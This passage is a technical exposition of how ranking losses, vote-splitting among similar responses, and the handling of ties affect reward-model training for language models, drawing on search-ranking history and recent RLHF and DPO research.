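$$P_s(j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It does the same with the judgments $y$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L = -\sum_j P_y(j) \log P_s(j)$$

With only two pages, this has the same form as RankNet's loss. With more, it behaves differently. The slope of the loss with respect to $s_j$ is $P_s(j) - P_y(j)$, so each page gets one push per query, however many rivals it has. The table shows the pushes for three pages with ratings of 2, 1 and 0 when the ranker starts by giving all three the same score:

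| Rating | Target probability of first place | Push from ListNet | Total push from RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.24 | −1.00 |

ListNet's upward pushes for a query add up to at most 1, while RankNet's total can grow with the number of pairs. For the query with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant pages, RankNet's total would start at 1,250. ListNet also concentrates on which page comes first, so it pushes the middle page down slightly.

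Cao and colleagues compared a linear version of ListNet with three pairwise methods (RankNet, a ranking support vector machine and RankBoost). ListNet did better than all three on three datasets: 50 queries on US government web pages, 106 queries on medical documents, and about 25,000 queries from a commercial search engine. The result favors training on lists, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping the independence assumption, because ListNet also changed the relative weight of queries and the emphasis on the top of the list.

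### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI met the same difficulty when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT. A judge ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and made one update from them, using the loss

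$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The reward model no longer overfitted, and it predicted unseen comparisons much better. Training also took less computation, because the model had to process each of the nine responses only once. Burges and his group had likewise reduced computation by combining RankNet's updates for each query.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. They add in a footnote that shuffling the comparisons could use each response for $K-1$ separate updates, and that their reward models tended to overfit after one pass through the data. Such repetition would cause overfitting even if eight different people had judged the eight pairs containing a response. The InstructGPT result is therefore good evidence for keeping a prompt's pairs together,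 but weaker evidence about how strongly one judge's comparisons depend on each other.

Dividing by the number of pairs matters because $K$, the number of responses ranked, varied. If every judge had ranked nine responses, the division would have multiplied the whole loss by the same constant.

| | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 36 |
| Pairs containing a given response | 3 | 8 |
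| Total weight of the prompt without division | 6 | 36 |
| Weight of each pair after division | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| Total weight of the prompt after division | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs makes a prompt with nine responses count as much as a prompt with four, instead of six times as much. This probably gives the longer ranking too little weight. A ranking of four contains three comparisons between neighbors and a ranking of nine contains eight, and the remaining pairs follow from those.

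### What 36 pairs are worth

The pairwise loss treats the probability of a ranking as the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Some of the total probability therefore goes to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. With three equally scored responses, cycles get a quarter of the probability. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, but their 36 pairs can be decided in about 69 billion ways, so if the scores are equal, the rankings together get only about 0.0005%.

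The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses still reflect one person's judgment, even when the loss is divided by 36. If a judge believes a false claim in one response and ranks it first when it belongs last, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong for the same reason. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which at 6 to 36 pairs each would make between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But those pairs came from only about 33,000 sets of responses, judged by some 40 contractors. More pairs per prompt would give the reward model more text to learn from, but no information about people outside that group.

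Treating related pairs as separate also makes test results look too precise. Statisticians correct for this with a standard formula. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and two observations from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of 36,000 test pairs right, and the pairs come from 1,000 rankings of nine responses. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about half a percentage point. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces them to the equivalent of 8,000 pairs and doubles the margin.

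Training and test data can be related too. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, limited each customer to 200 prompts, and ensured that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. Many newer datasets have only one pair per prompt, which removes the problem of shared responses. Pairs judged by the same person are still related, and developers can't correct for this unless they record who judged each pair.

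### When a third option changes the choice

Scores say nothing about which items appear together. In the Luce model, where a judge picks each option with probability proportional to $e^r$, the odds between two options are $e^{r_1 - r_2}$ whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any two sets of options $S$ and $T$ that both contain $a$ and $b$, it requires

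$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(a \mid T)}{P(b \mid T)}$$

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* why this assumption fails for text. In their example, a program has to guess a person's favorite pet, and half of people prefer dogs while the other half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. If "feline" is added, it gets the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing, and three equal scores require each option to win a third of the time. But "dog" would still win half the time, and "cat" and "feline" would share the rest.

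In web search, this problem appears as redundancy. If the best page for a query has four copies, a ranker that scores pages one at a time gives all five about the same score and puts them all at the top of the list. A user who has read the first gets nothing from the others. In 1998, Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed choosing results one after another and subtracting a penalty from each page's relevance for its similarity to the pages already chosen. Suppose relevance and similarity each have a weight of 0.5. A copy with a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 1 gets $0.445 - 0.5$, which is below zero. A page on another meaning of the query, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1, gets $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$ and takes second place.

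Measures of success also changed. In 2008, Charles Clarke and colleagues published a version of NDCG that reduces the credit for a piece of information with each higher-ranked result that contains it. If each reduction is one half, the third page to state a fact earns a quarter of the original credit.

Users of an assistant rarely see duplicate responses, but reward-model data can contain many because developers often use the same language model to generate several responses to a prompt.

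### Picking the best of several responses

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and judges choose among two almost identical pasta recipes and one curry. If 60% of the judges want pasta and split evenly between the two versions, each pasta recipe gets 30% of the votes and the curry gets 40%. A reward model that matches these shares scores the curry higher than either pasta recipe by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, though most judges prefer pasta. These numbers come from a thought experiment by Xu and colleagues. If the judges saw only one pasta recipe and the curry, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the pasta would score higher by 0.41.

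Xu and colleagues work out when the majority loses in general. They assume that responses fall into two types, that each judge likes one type and is indifferent between responses of that type, and that a language model writes the majority's type with probability $\zeta$. If judges pick the best of $n$ responses, the majority's type gets the lower score whenever its share of the judges is less than

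$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1 - \zeta)^n}$$

This is the average share of the places that the majority's type takes up when both types are present. For a language model that writes that type 80% of the time, the thresholds are:

| Responses per prompt | Share of judges needed for the higher score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

When people choose among more than two responses, similar responses split the vote. If a language model already writes mostly the kind of response people want, this makes it harder for that kind to win. Pairs avoid the problem because the threshold for winning is always 50%.

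The group then tested this with real text. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and the answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which gave more information. GPT-4 also judged the answers, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The group trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and another on 800 sets of four, each with three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. On 1,000 new pairs, the first reward model predicted GPT-4's choice about 70% of the time. The second did so less than half the time because it tended to prefer GPT-3.5's answers.

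The formula predicts that reversal. If the single GPT-3.5 answer wins 30% of the votes and three GPT-4 answers split the other 70% evenly, each GPT-4 answer gets about 23%, and the GPT-3.5 answer ends up 0.25 ahead. Xu and colleagues report results for only this prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results. They also say the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary RLHF, which trains on pairs. The four-response loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 is more vulnerable.

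### Pairs, picks and rankings

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a choice among several responses into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what the judges recorded. If the data contain only each judge's favorite, each vote becomes two pairs in which the favorite beats the others. The curry then beats the first pasta recipe in 40% of votes and loses to it in 30%, which leads to the same scores as before. The judges who picked the second pasta recipe would also have chosen the first over the curry, but the data don't include that preference.

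A full ranking contains that information. The table assumes that all judges rank their favorite type first and order the two pasta recipes at random:

| What the judge records | Loss | Predicted share who prefer a pasta recipe to the curry |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between one pasta recipe and the curry | Pairwise | 60% |
| Favorite of three | Luce model | 43% |
| Favorite of three, split into pairs | Pairwise | 43% |
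| Ranking of three, split into pairs | Pairwise | 60% |
| Ranking of three | Luce model | 67% |

The last row is a listwise loss applied to human rankings. The Luce model gives the six possible rankings a total probability of 1, so this loss, unlike the pairwise loss, gives no probability to impossible cycles. But it also assumes IIA each time the judge picks the best of the remaining responses. When a pasta lover ranks one pasta recipe first, the other pasta recipe always beats the curry for second place, and the loss counts this as new evidence for pasta. ListNet didn't have this problem in search, because its targets came from relevance judgments of individual pages, and two equally good copies of a page could both be rated highly.

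For assistants, splitting full rankings into pairs miscounts the evidence but handles the duplicates in this example correctly, while a listwise loss counts each ranking as one event but gets the duplicates somewhat wrong. InstructGPT's method, which uses full rankings and makes one update per prompt, looks like a sensible compromise.

Recent work has mostly applied listwise losses to the policy. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* trains the policy with three losses from search. One contrasts the best response with several worse ones, another multiplies the probabilities of all pairs in a ranking, and the third, ListMLE, uses the Luce model. The policy writes ten responses per prompt in each round, and candidates from earlier rounds stay in the pool. An existing reward model still scores each response separately. The reported gains come from the loss together with the choice of candidates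 and difficult wrong answers, so they don't measure what a listwise loss would do for a reward model.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Duplicate responses can distort a ranking even when responses are judged two at a time. When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda counts, and each copy of a response is counted as another rival.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of judges. The first group has 40% of the judges and ranks three responses A, B, C. The second has 30% and ranks them C, A, B, and the third has 30% and ranks them B, C, A. Every judge follows a Bradley-Terry model, with each response ten times as strong as the next. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Now add an exact copy of C:

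| Response | Average win rate, three responses | Fitted score | Average win rate with a copy of C | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.47 | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

The win rates include a half-win for each response against itself, and the scores leave out the small penalty on large scores that Procaccia and colleagues use. Adding a copy of C moves B ahead of A, even though no judge changed an opinion, because the copy adds a matchup that A usually loses and B usually wins.

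Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate can't change the result in this way. Procaccia and colleagues extend the idea to approximate clones, such as a response in which a synonym replaces one adjective. A small enough change in the text should then produce only a small change in the scores. They prove that the standard method fails this test and propose weighting every response by how unusual it is. Each response gets the share $w$ of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and the loss for a pair is multiplied by both responses' weights:

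$$-\sum_{a,\,b} w(a)\, w(b)\, P(a \succ b) \log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

If three responses sit at corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the last one lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-duplicates share the remaining 0.42. In the example with A, B and C, the two copies of C would split C's weight, and A would stay ahead.

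Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also played three kinds of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted version gave each topic roughly the same score on both datasets. The researchers built the data to demonstrate the effect, and they point out that the results don't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

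The weights also depend on the measure of distance between texts. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning, and their proof assumes that judges value nearby responses almost equally. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may be close by that measure but deserve very different scores. A bizarre response may have few neighbors and so get a large weight. Some duplicates may also be worth leaving alone, because if a policy produces a certain kind of answer most of the time, a developer has good reason to care most about how other answers compare with it.

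Another option is to change the goal of training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates preferences among three responses, R, B and G. RLHF almost always chose B, the majority's favorite, when only R and B were available, but almost always chose R once G was added. A maximal lottery, which is the equilibrium policy that Nash learning is designed to find, chose B nearly every time with or without G.

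The paper concludes that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA, but this holds only in cases like the one it simulated. In the burn example, the equilibrium policy would always give A if A and B were the only responses, but adding C would reduce A's share to a third. Maximal lotteries do handle copies well. For the judges in the cloning example, the equilibrium gives A and C about 42.5% each and B 15%, and adding a copy of C would only split C's share.

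### Judges whose standards shift

The problems so far have come from the formula, with judges whose opinions were fixed. But people's opinions can also depend on which options they see. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding a third product could make one of two existing products more popular if the new one was clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than the other. This violates IIA, under which a third option can only take votes from the first two in proportion to their existing shares.

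Search judges show a related effect over the course of a session. Falk Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that judges who began with only irrelevant documents later gave higher grades to a shared set of documents than judges who had begun with relevant ones. Comparing two pages side by side should reduce this problem, because a judge who has become more lenient is more lenient toward both. Pairs built from grades, as RankNet's were, can still be affected when the grades come from different days or different judges.

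Comparing two items can still draw a rater's attention to whatever differs between them. A typo is easy to notice when the other item is the same text without it, but the rater may miss it when the other item is a different answer.

There is little direct evidence on how much this affects judgments of assistant responses. In the Oppenheimer experiment, the simulated judges chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time whether they saw two answers or four, so their preference between the two types didn't change. But the experiment used only one model as the judge and one factual question. To measure the effect in people, a developer would need to show the same response next to several different responses, or the same pair with and without a third response, because the effect can't be measured from data in which each response appears only once.

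## The treatment of ties

In a forced choice, a judge who finds two responses equally good still has to name a winner. A developer who allows ties has to decide how to handle them, because the pairwise loss assigns no probability to a tie. Search engineers usually left tied pairs out, but some tested ways to keep them.

### RankNet's experiment with ties

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet's target of one half for ties on artificial data, in which each item had 50 random features and a random polynomial determined its relevance. Two items for the same query tied if they had the same relevance level. The table gives the share of test pairs that RankNet put in the right order:

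| Training items | Pairs without ties | Pairs with ties | Correct without ties | Correct with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,060 | 2,450 | 0.595 | 0.596 |
| 500 | 10,282 | 12,250 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 24,500 | 0.681 | 0.682 |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 122,500 | 0.690 | 0.688 |

Burges and colleagues found that ties, which made up about a sixth of the pairs, had almost no effect on the results. They limited this conclusion to "this kind of data".

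In web search, graded data probably already contain most of what a tie would add. Two items at level 3 both rank below every level-4 item for the query and above every level-2 item, so the pairs with different grades already keep their scores close together. An assistant response, however, typically appears in only one comparison. If the judge calls that comparison a tie and the developer drops it, the training data contain nothing about either response.

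### Giving ties a probability of their own

In *Learning to Rank with Ties* (2008), Ke Zhou and colleagues treated a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. They trained rankers on ties and strict preferences together and reported better rankings on three public datasets. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one way to build such a model in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues explain the reasoning behind both in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024).

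Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences. Suppose item $i$ leads item $j$ by $d = s_i - s_j$, and the judge perceives this lead plus a random error from the standard logistic distribution. If the judge picks $i$ whenever the perceived lead is above zero, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper required the perceived lead to exceed a threshold $\alpha$ before the judge names a winner:

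$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to ties. With strengths $p_i = e^{s_i}$ and $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the formulas become

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, p_i\, p_j}{(p_i + \theta p_j)(\theta p_i + p_j)}$$

where $\sim$ stands for a tie. If $\theta = 2$ and the items are equally strong, each wins with probability $1/(1+2)$, or one third, and the chance of a tie is $3/(3 \times 3)$, also one third. If $\theta = 1$, ties have zero probability and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

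Davidson wanted to keep a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper's lacks, which is that the odds of $i$ winning rather than losing are $p_i / p_j$. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

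The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu = 1$, equal items again win, tie and lose a third of the time each. As one item pulls ahead, the two models separate:

| Lead of $i$ over $j$ | Rao-Kupper, $\theta = 2$: win / tie / loss | Davidson, $\nu = 1$: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.51 / 0.31 / 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.79 / 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 |
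| 3 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.18 / 0.04 |

### What ignoring ties does to the scores

Suppose judges do follow one of these models, but the developer fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The damage depends on what happened to the ties. For a single pair with a true lead of 2 and plenty of judgments, the fitted leads are:

| Handling of ties | Judges follow Rao-Kupper | Judges follow Davidson |
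|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Count each as half a win for both items | 1.83 | 1.31 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties discards data but leaves the scores correct. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties exaggerates the stronger item's lead, because many comparisons that the weaker item might have won become ties. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the lead under both models. The stronger item stays ahead under either model and either treatment, so a search engine would lose little. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the lead, so the treatment of ties changes the policy trained with a reward model.

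Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove the shrinkage for judges who follow Rao and Kupper's model and break ties at random when forced to choose. The fitted lead falls short of the true one by at most

$$\log \frac{1 + \theta^2}{2\theta}$$

This is 0.22 for $\theta = 2$ and 0.96 for $\theta = 5$.

### What reward-model projects did with near-equal responses

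Developers of reward models have handled ties in several ways. The projects in the table include WebGPT, an OpenAI model from 2021 that searched the web to answer questions, and Llama 3, Meta's 2024 successor to Llama 2.

| Project | What judges could record | What training used |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's games and robots | A preference, a tie, or "can't compare" | Target of one half for ties; other undecided pairs dropped |
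| WebGPT | A preference or a tie | Target of one half for ties |
| InstructGPT | A ranking, with ties encouraged | Tied pairs dropped |
| Llama 2 | A forced choice and its strength | All pairs, with a larger margin for stronger preferences |
| Llama 3 | A forced choice and its strength | Pairs of similar responses dropped |

Christiano and colleagues note that two clips from a video game often both earn no points, and that these ties are quite useful for training the reward model as long as they aren't too common. The condition matters because a tie only trains the model to give the two clips similar scores. If every pair in the data were a tie, a reward model that gave everything the same score would fit perfectly.

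InstructGPT's judges did the work of marking ties, and training then ignored it. Llama 2's judges had no tie option. They picked one response and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta used these labels to add a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the chosen response's lead in score, so training widens the gap for longer. Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four labels, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When two responses have equal scores, a margin of 3 raises the size of the loss gradient with respect to their score difference from 0.50 to 0.95.

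Adding the margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness by only about half a percentage point, mostly on pairs with a clear winner. Larger margins also tended to split the scores into a high group and a low group, which can disturb reinforcement learning. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

The margin loss has the same form as Rao and Kupper's probability of a win, with $m$ in place of the threshold $\alpha$. But Rao and Kupper's model also has a tie term, which pulls the scores of near-equal responses together. Llama 2's loss gave such responses a margin of 0, which is the ordinary pairwise loss, so training still pushed apart the scores of two responses that the judge could barely distinguish.

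### Forced choices between equal responses

If judges pick at random between equal responses, half the judgments have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0. With $P$ as the predicted probability that one particular response wins, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log P - \tfrac{1}{2} \log (1 - P)$$

If annotators who must choose between tied items pick each with equal probability, the average loss equals RankNet's loss for a target of one half. Random forced choices therefore lead to the same best-fitting scores as recorded ties, but they are noisier. When two scores are already equal, a recorded tie leaves them unchanged, while each random choice pushes them apart in one direction or the other. These pushes cancel over many judgments, though a large network may memorize some of the random choices first.

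The harm is greater when judges settle ties by something other than quality. Suppose 40% of comparisons are between equally good responses, and judges pick the longer one in 80% of those. In the other 60%, length has nothing to do with quality and the longer response wins half the time. Overall, longer responses win

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

of comparisons. A reward model can fit this by giving longer responses a lead of 0.49. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training on that reward makes a long response more than 130 times as likely, relative to an equally good short one, as it was before. More judgments of the same kind would only make the reward model more certain of the false preference. Allowing ties would remove it, whether the developer then dropped them or used a target of one half.

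Position on the screen is less of a risk than length, because a reward model scores each response separately and isn't told where it appeared. If the developer shuffles the order, a judge who always picks the left response in a tie is effectively choosing at random. The bias affects the scores only when position is correlated with the text, for example if the newer model's response always appears on the left.

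Good evidence suggests that choices between near-equal responses are unreliable. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that human judges had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". *Judging the Judges* (Lin Shi et al., 2024) reported that position bias in model judges depends strongly on the difference in quality between two answers. Neither result measures how much a reward model learns from such choices, so the length calculation shows a mechanism rather than an observed effect.

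Forced choices can also reveal real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model judge that scored responses one at a time gave both responses in a pair the same score about 60% of the time. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, one response was better by the reference standard. When the judge compared the responses in these pairs directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Those ties came from a coarse scale, as when two web pages of different quality receive the same grade.

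Whether to force a choice depends on why the judge sees a tie. A developer can check by taking a sample of apparent ties and requiring several judges to pick a winner for each pair, with the order of the responses shuffled. If the judges agree on a winner, and it isn't simply the longer response, the pair probably wasn't a tie.

### Training on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when ties enter the training data. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model. In DPO, a response's implied score measures how much training has raised its probability:

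$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

In one of the group's translation tasks, a language model wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly better one counted as the winner for ordinary DPO. The group also tested translation from French and summaries of Reddit posts.

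Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policy worse at nearly every distance from the original model, which supports the common practice of dropping them. When the loss used Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's probabilities instead, policies trained with ties performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the original model.

The tests on unseen translation pairs show what dropping ties costs. Each model had to classify pairs as clear or tied, with Rao and Kupper's formula as the rule:

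| Training loss and data | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of the lead in tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs usually predicted a near-certain winner between two translations of almost equal quality, because nothing in its training data had penalized a large score difference in such pairs. Dropping ties keeps false preferences out of the labels, but it doesn't stop the model from predicting them.

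Liu, Ge and Zhu looked for the same benefit in conversations. They couldn't find suitable human data with ties, so they asked two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were equally good. Llama labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labelled 3,553. The researchers trained policies with and without Rao and Kupper's tie term, and had the model that hadn't labelled the ties judge the results. The more ties the training set contained, the better the version with the tie term did. When the training set consisted only of ties, that version won clearly more than half of the comparisons that had a winner.

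That extreme case compares two ways of treating the same near-equal pairs, because the ordinary version had to learn from the choices HH-RLHF's human judges were forced to make. The result suggests that some of those choices were worse than no preference at all. But a language model judged which pairs were ties, and at their natural rate of about 0.5% to 2%, ties would hardly have affected training.

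Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to correct the shrinkage in data without ties by adjusting the loss. With a small model, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. This gain is hard to attribute to correcting the shrinkage, because they proved that shrinkage leaves the order of responses unchanged, and accuracy depends only on that order. The adjustment probably helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how strongly each pair affected a model trained for only one pass.

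### Questions with several right answers

The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) directly tests how reward models score equally good responses. It includes 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct color to another.

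The score for this part combines two tests. The first is whether all the correct answers outscore all the incorrect ones. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" 4, "blue" 2 and "brown" 1, and only "brown" is incorrect. These scores pass the first test but fail the second, because red is 3 points above blue while blue is only 1 point above brown. A policy trained on this reward model would gain more by switching from blue to red than from brown to blue, so it would learn to answer "red" every time. Malik and colleagues give this loss of variety as a reason for the second test.

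These are some of the scores they published, with the average over all six parts of the benchmark for comparison:

| Model | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik's group's own reward model, 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Malik's group's own reward model, 8B | 76.4 | 72.8 |
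| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Malik's group trained its own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a reward model can score 88.3 on ties without any tie outcome in its loss. A strong base model may represent "red" and "green" as both correct, and so give them similar scores because it computes both from shared features. The best model overall was only middling on ties, so good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model handles ties well.

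The test covers easy ties, in which the answers are short and plainly correct. It doesn't show whether a reward model gives similar scores to two long essays of equal merit. Scores on this part were also less closely linked to best-of-N performance than scores on most other parts, perhaps because none of the tasks in that comparison had many right answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) later dropped all 102 prompts because its evaluation expects one correct response among four.

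### What a draw between chatbots means

Ties are much more common on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. Researchers disagree about what those ties mean. The leaderboard has counted a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two models' ratings together. This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the models are about equally good.

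Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw usually doesn't mean the two models are equally strong. In their three datasets of public votes, 30% to 40% of comparisons were draws. When they tested four rating systems, skipping the rating updates for draws improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms. Removing the same number of votes at random had no such effect. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference, though draws were slightly rarer when the gap was very large.

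Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties cluster among pairs of models with small winning margins, as the formulas of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson predict. However, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that both formulas fit Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%. When they replaced the single tie parameter with several for each chatbot, the errors fell by a factor of about a hundred. How often two models tie must therefore depend on more than how closely matched they are.

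Similarity between the responses explains part of the rest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, while unrelated models tied in 35%. When model pairs were grouped by how close their scores were, the difference remained in most groups. Pairs of models whose answers had more similar wording also tied more often. On an easy factual prompt, a weak model and a strong one may write nearly the same sentence, which gives voters little reason to prefer either.

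The handling of ties also affects conclusions about the other votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether votes between two versions of a model are as one-sided as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The log odds were 1.37 times the predicted value when the researchers dropped ties, but 1.19 times when they counted ties as half-wins.

Tang's advice to ignore draws applies to rating chatbots but not to reward models. A chatbot's rating is an average over all prompts, so a draw on "What is the capital of France?" is weak evidence of how good the chatbot is. A reward model scores the two responses themselves. If both say "Paris", the reward model should learn to give them equal scores, however much the chatbots differ.

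### Equal, incomparable and equally bad

A judge who doesn't pick a winner may mean that the responses are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that neither is acceptable. These judgments call for different training data:

| Judgment | Difference between the scores | Level of the scores | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Close to zero | Acceptable | A tie outcome or a target of one half |
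| Incomparable | Unknown | Unknown | Leave the pair out, or judge each criterion separately |
| Both bad | Unknown | Below the judge's standard | A separate label for absolute quality |

Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability by imagining a small improvement. If a funny poem and a moving one are exactly equal, correcting an obvious typo in the funny one should make it the better of the two. If the judge still can't choose, the poems probably weren't equal. The correction must be large enough for the judge to notice, since under Rao and Kupper's model a tiny improvement wouldn't break an ordinary tie either. Using a target of one half for incomparable responses would teach the reward model to score them as exactly equal, even though the judge never said they were. That is a good reason to drop those pairs, as Christiano did.

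Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". A voter may choose "both are bad" when one response contains a small error and the other gives dangerous advice. If a developer records this vote as a tie, training pulls the two scores together, and the reward model becomes less able to steer the policy toward the less harmful response when no good one is available.

Ordinary comparisons can't show whether the better of two responses is any good, because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. A "both are bad" vote adds some of this missing information by placing both responses below a standard. In principle, a developer could use such votes to put the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

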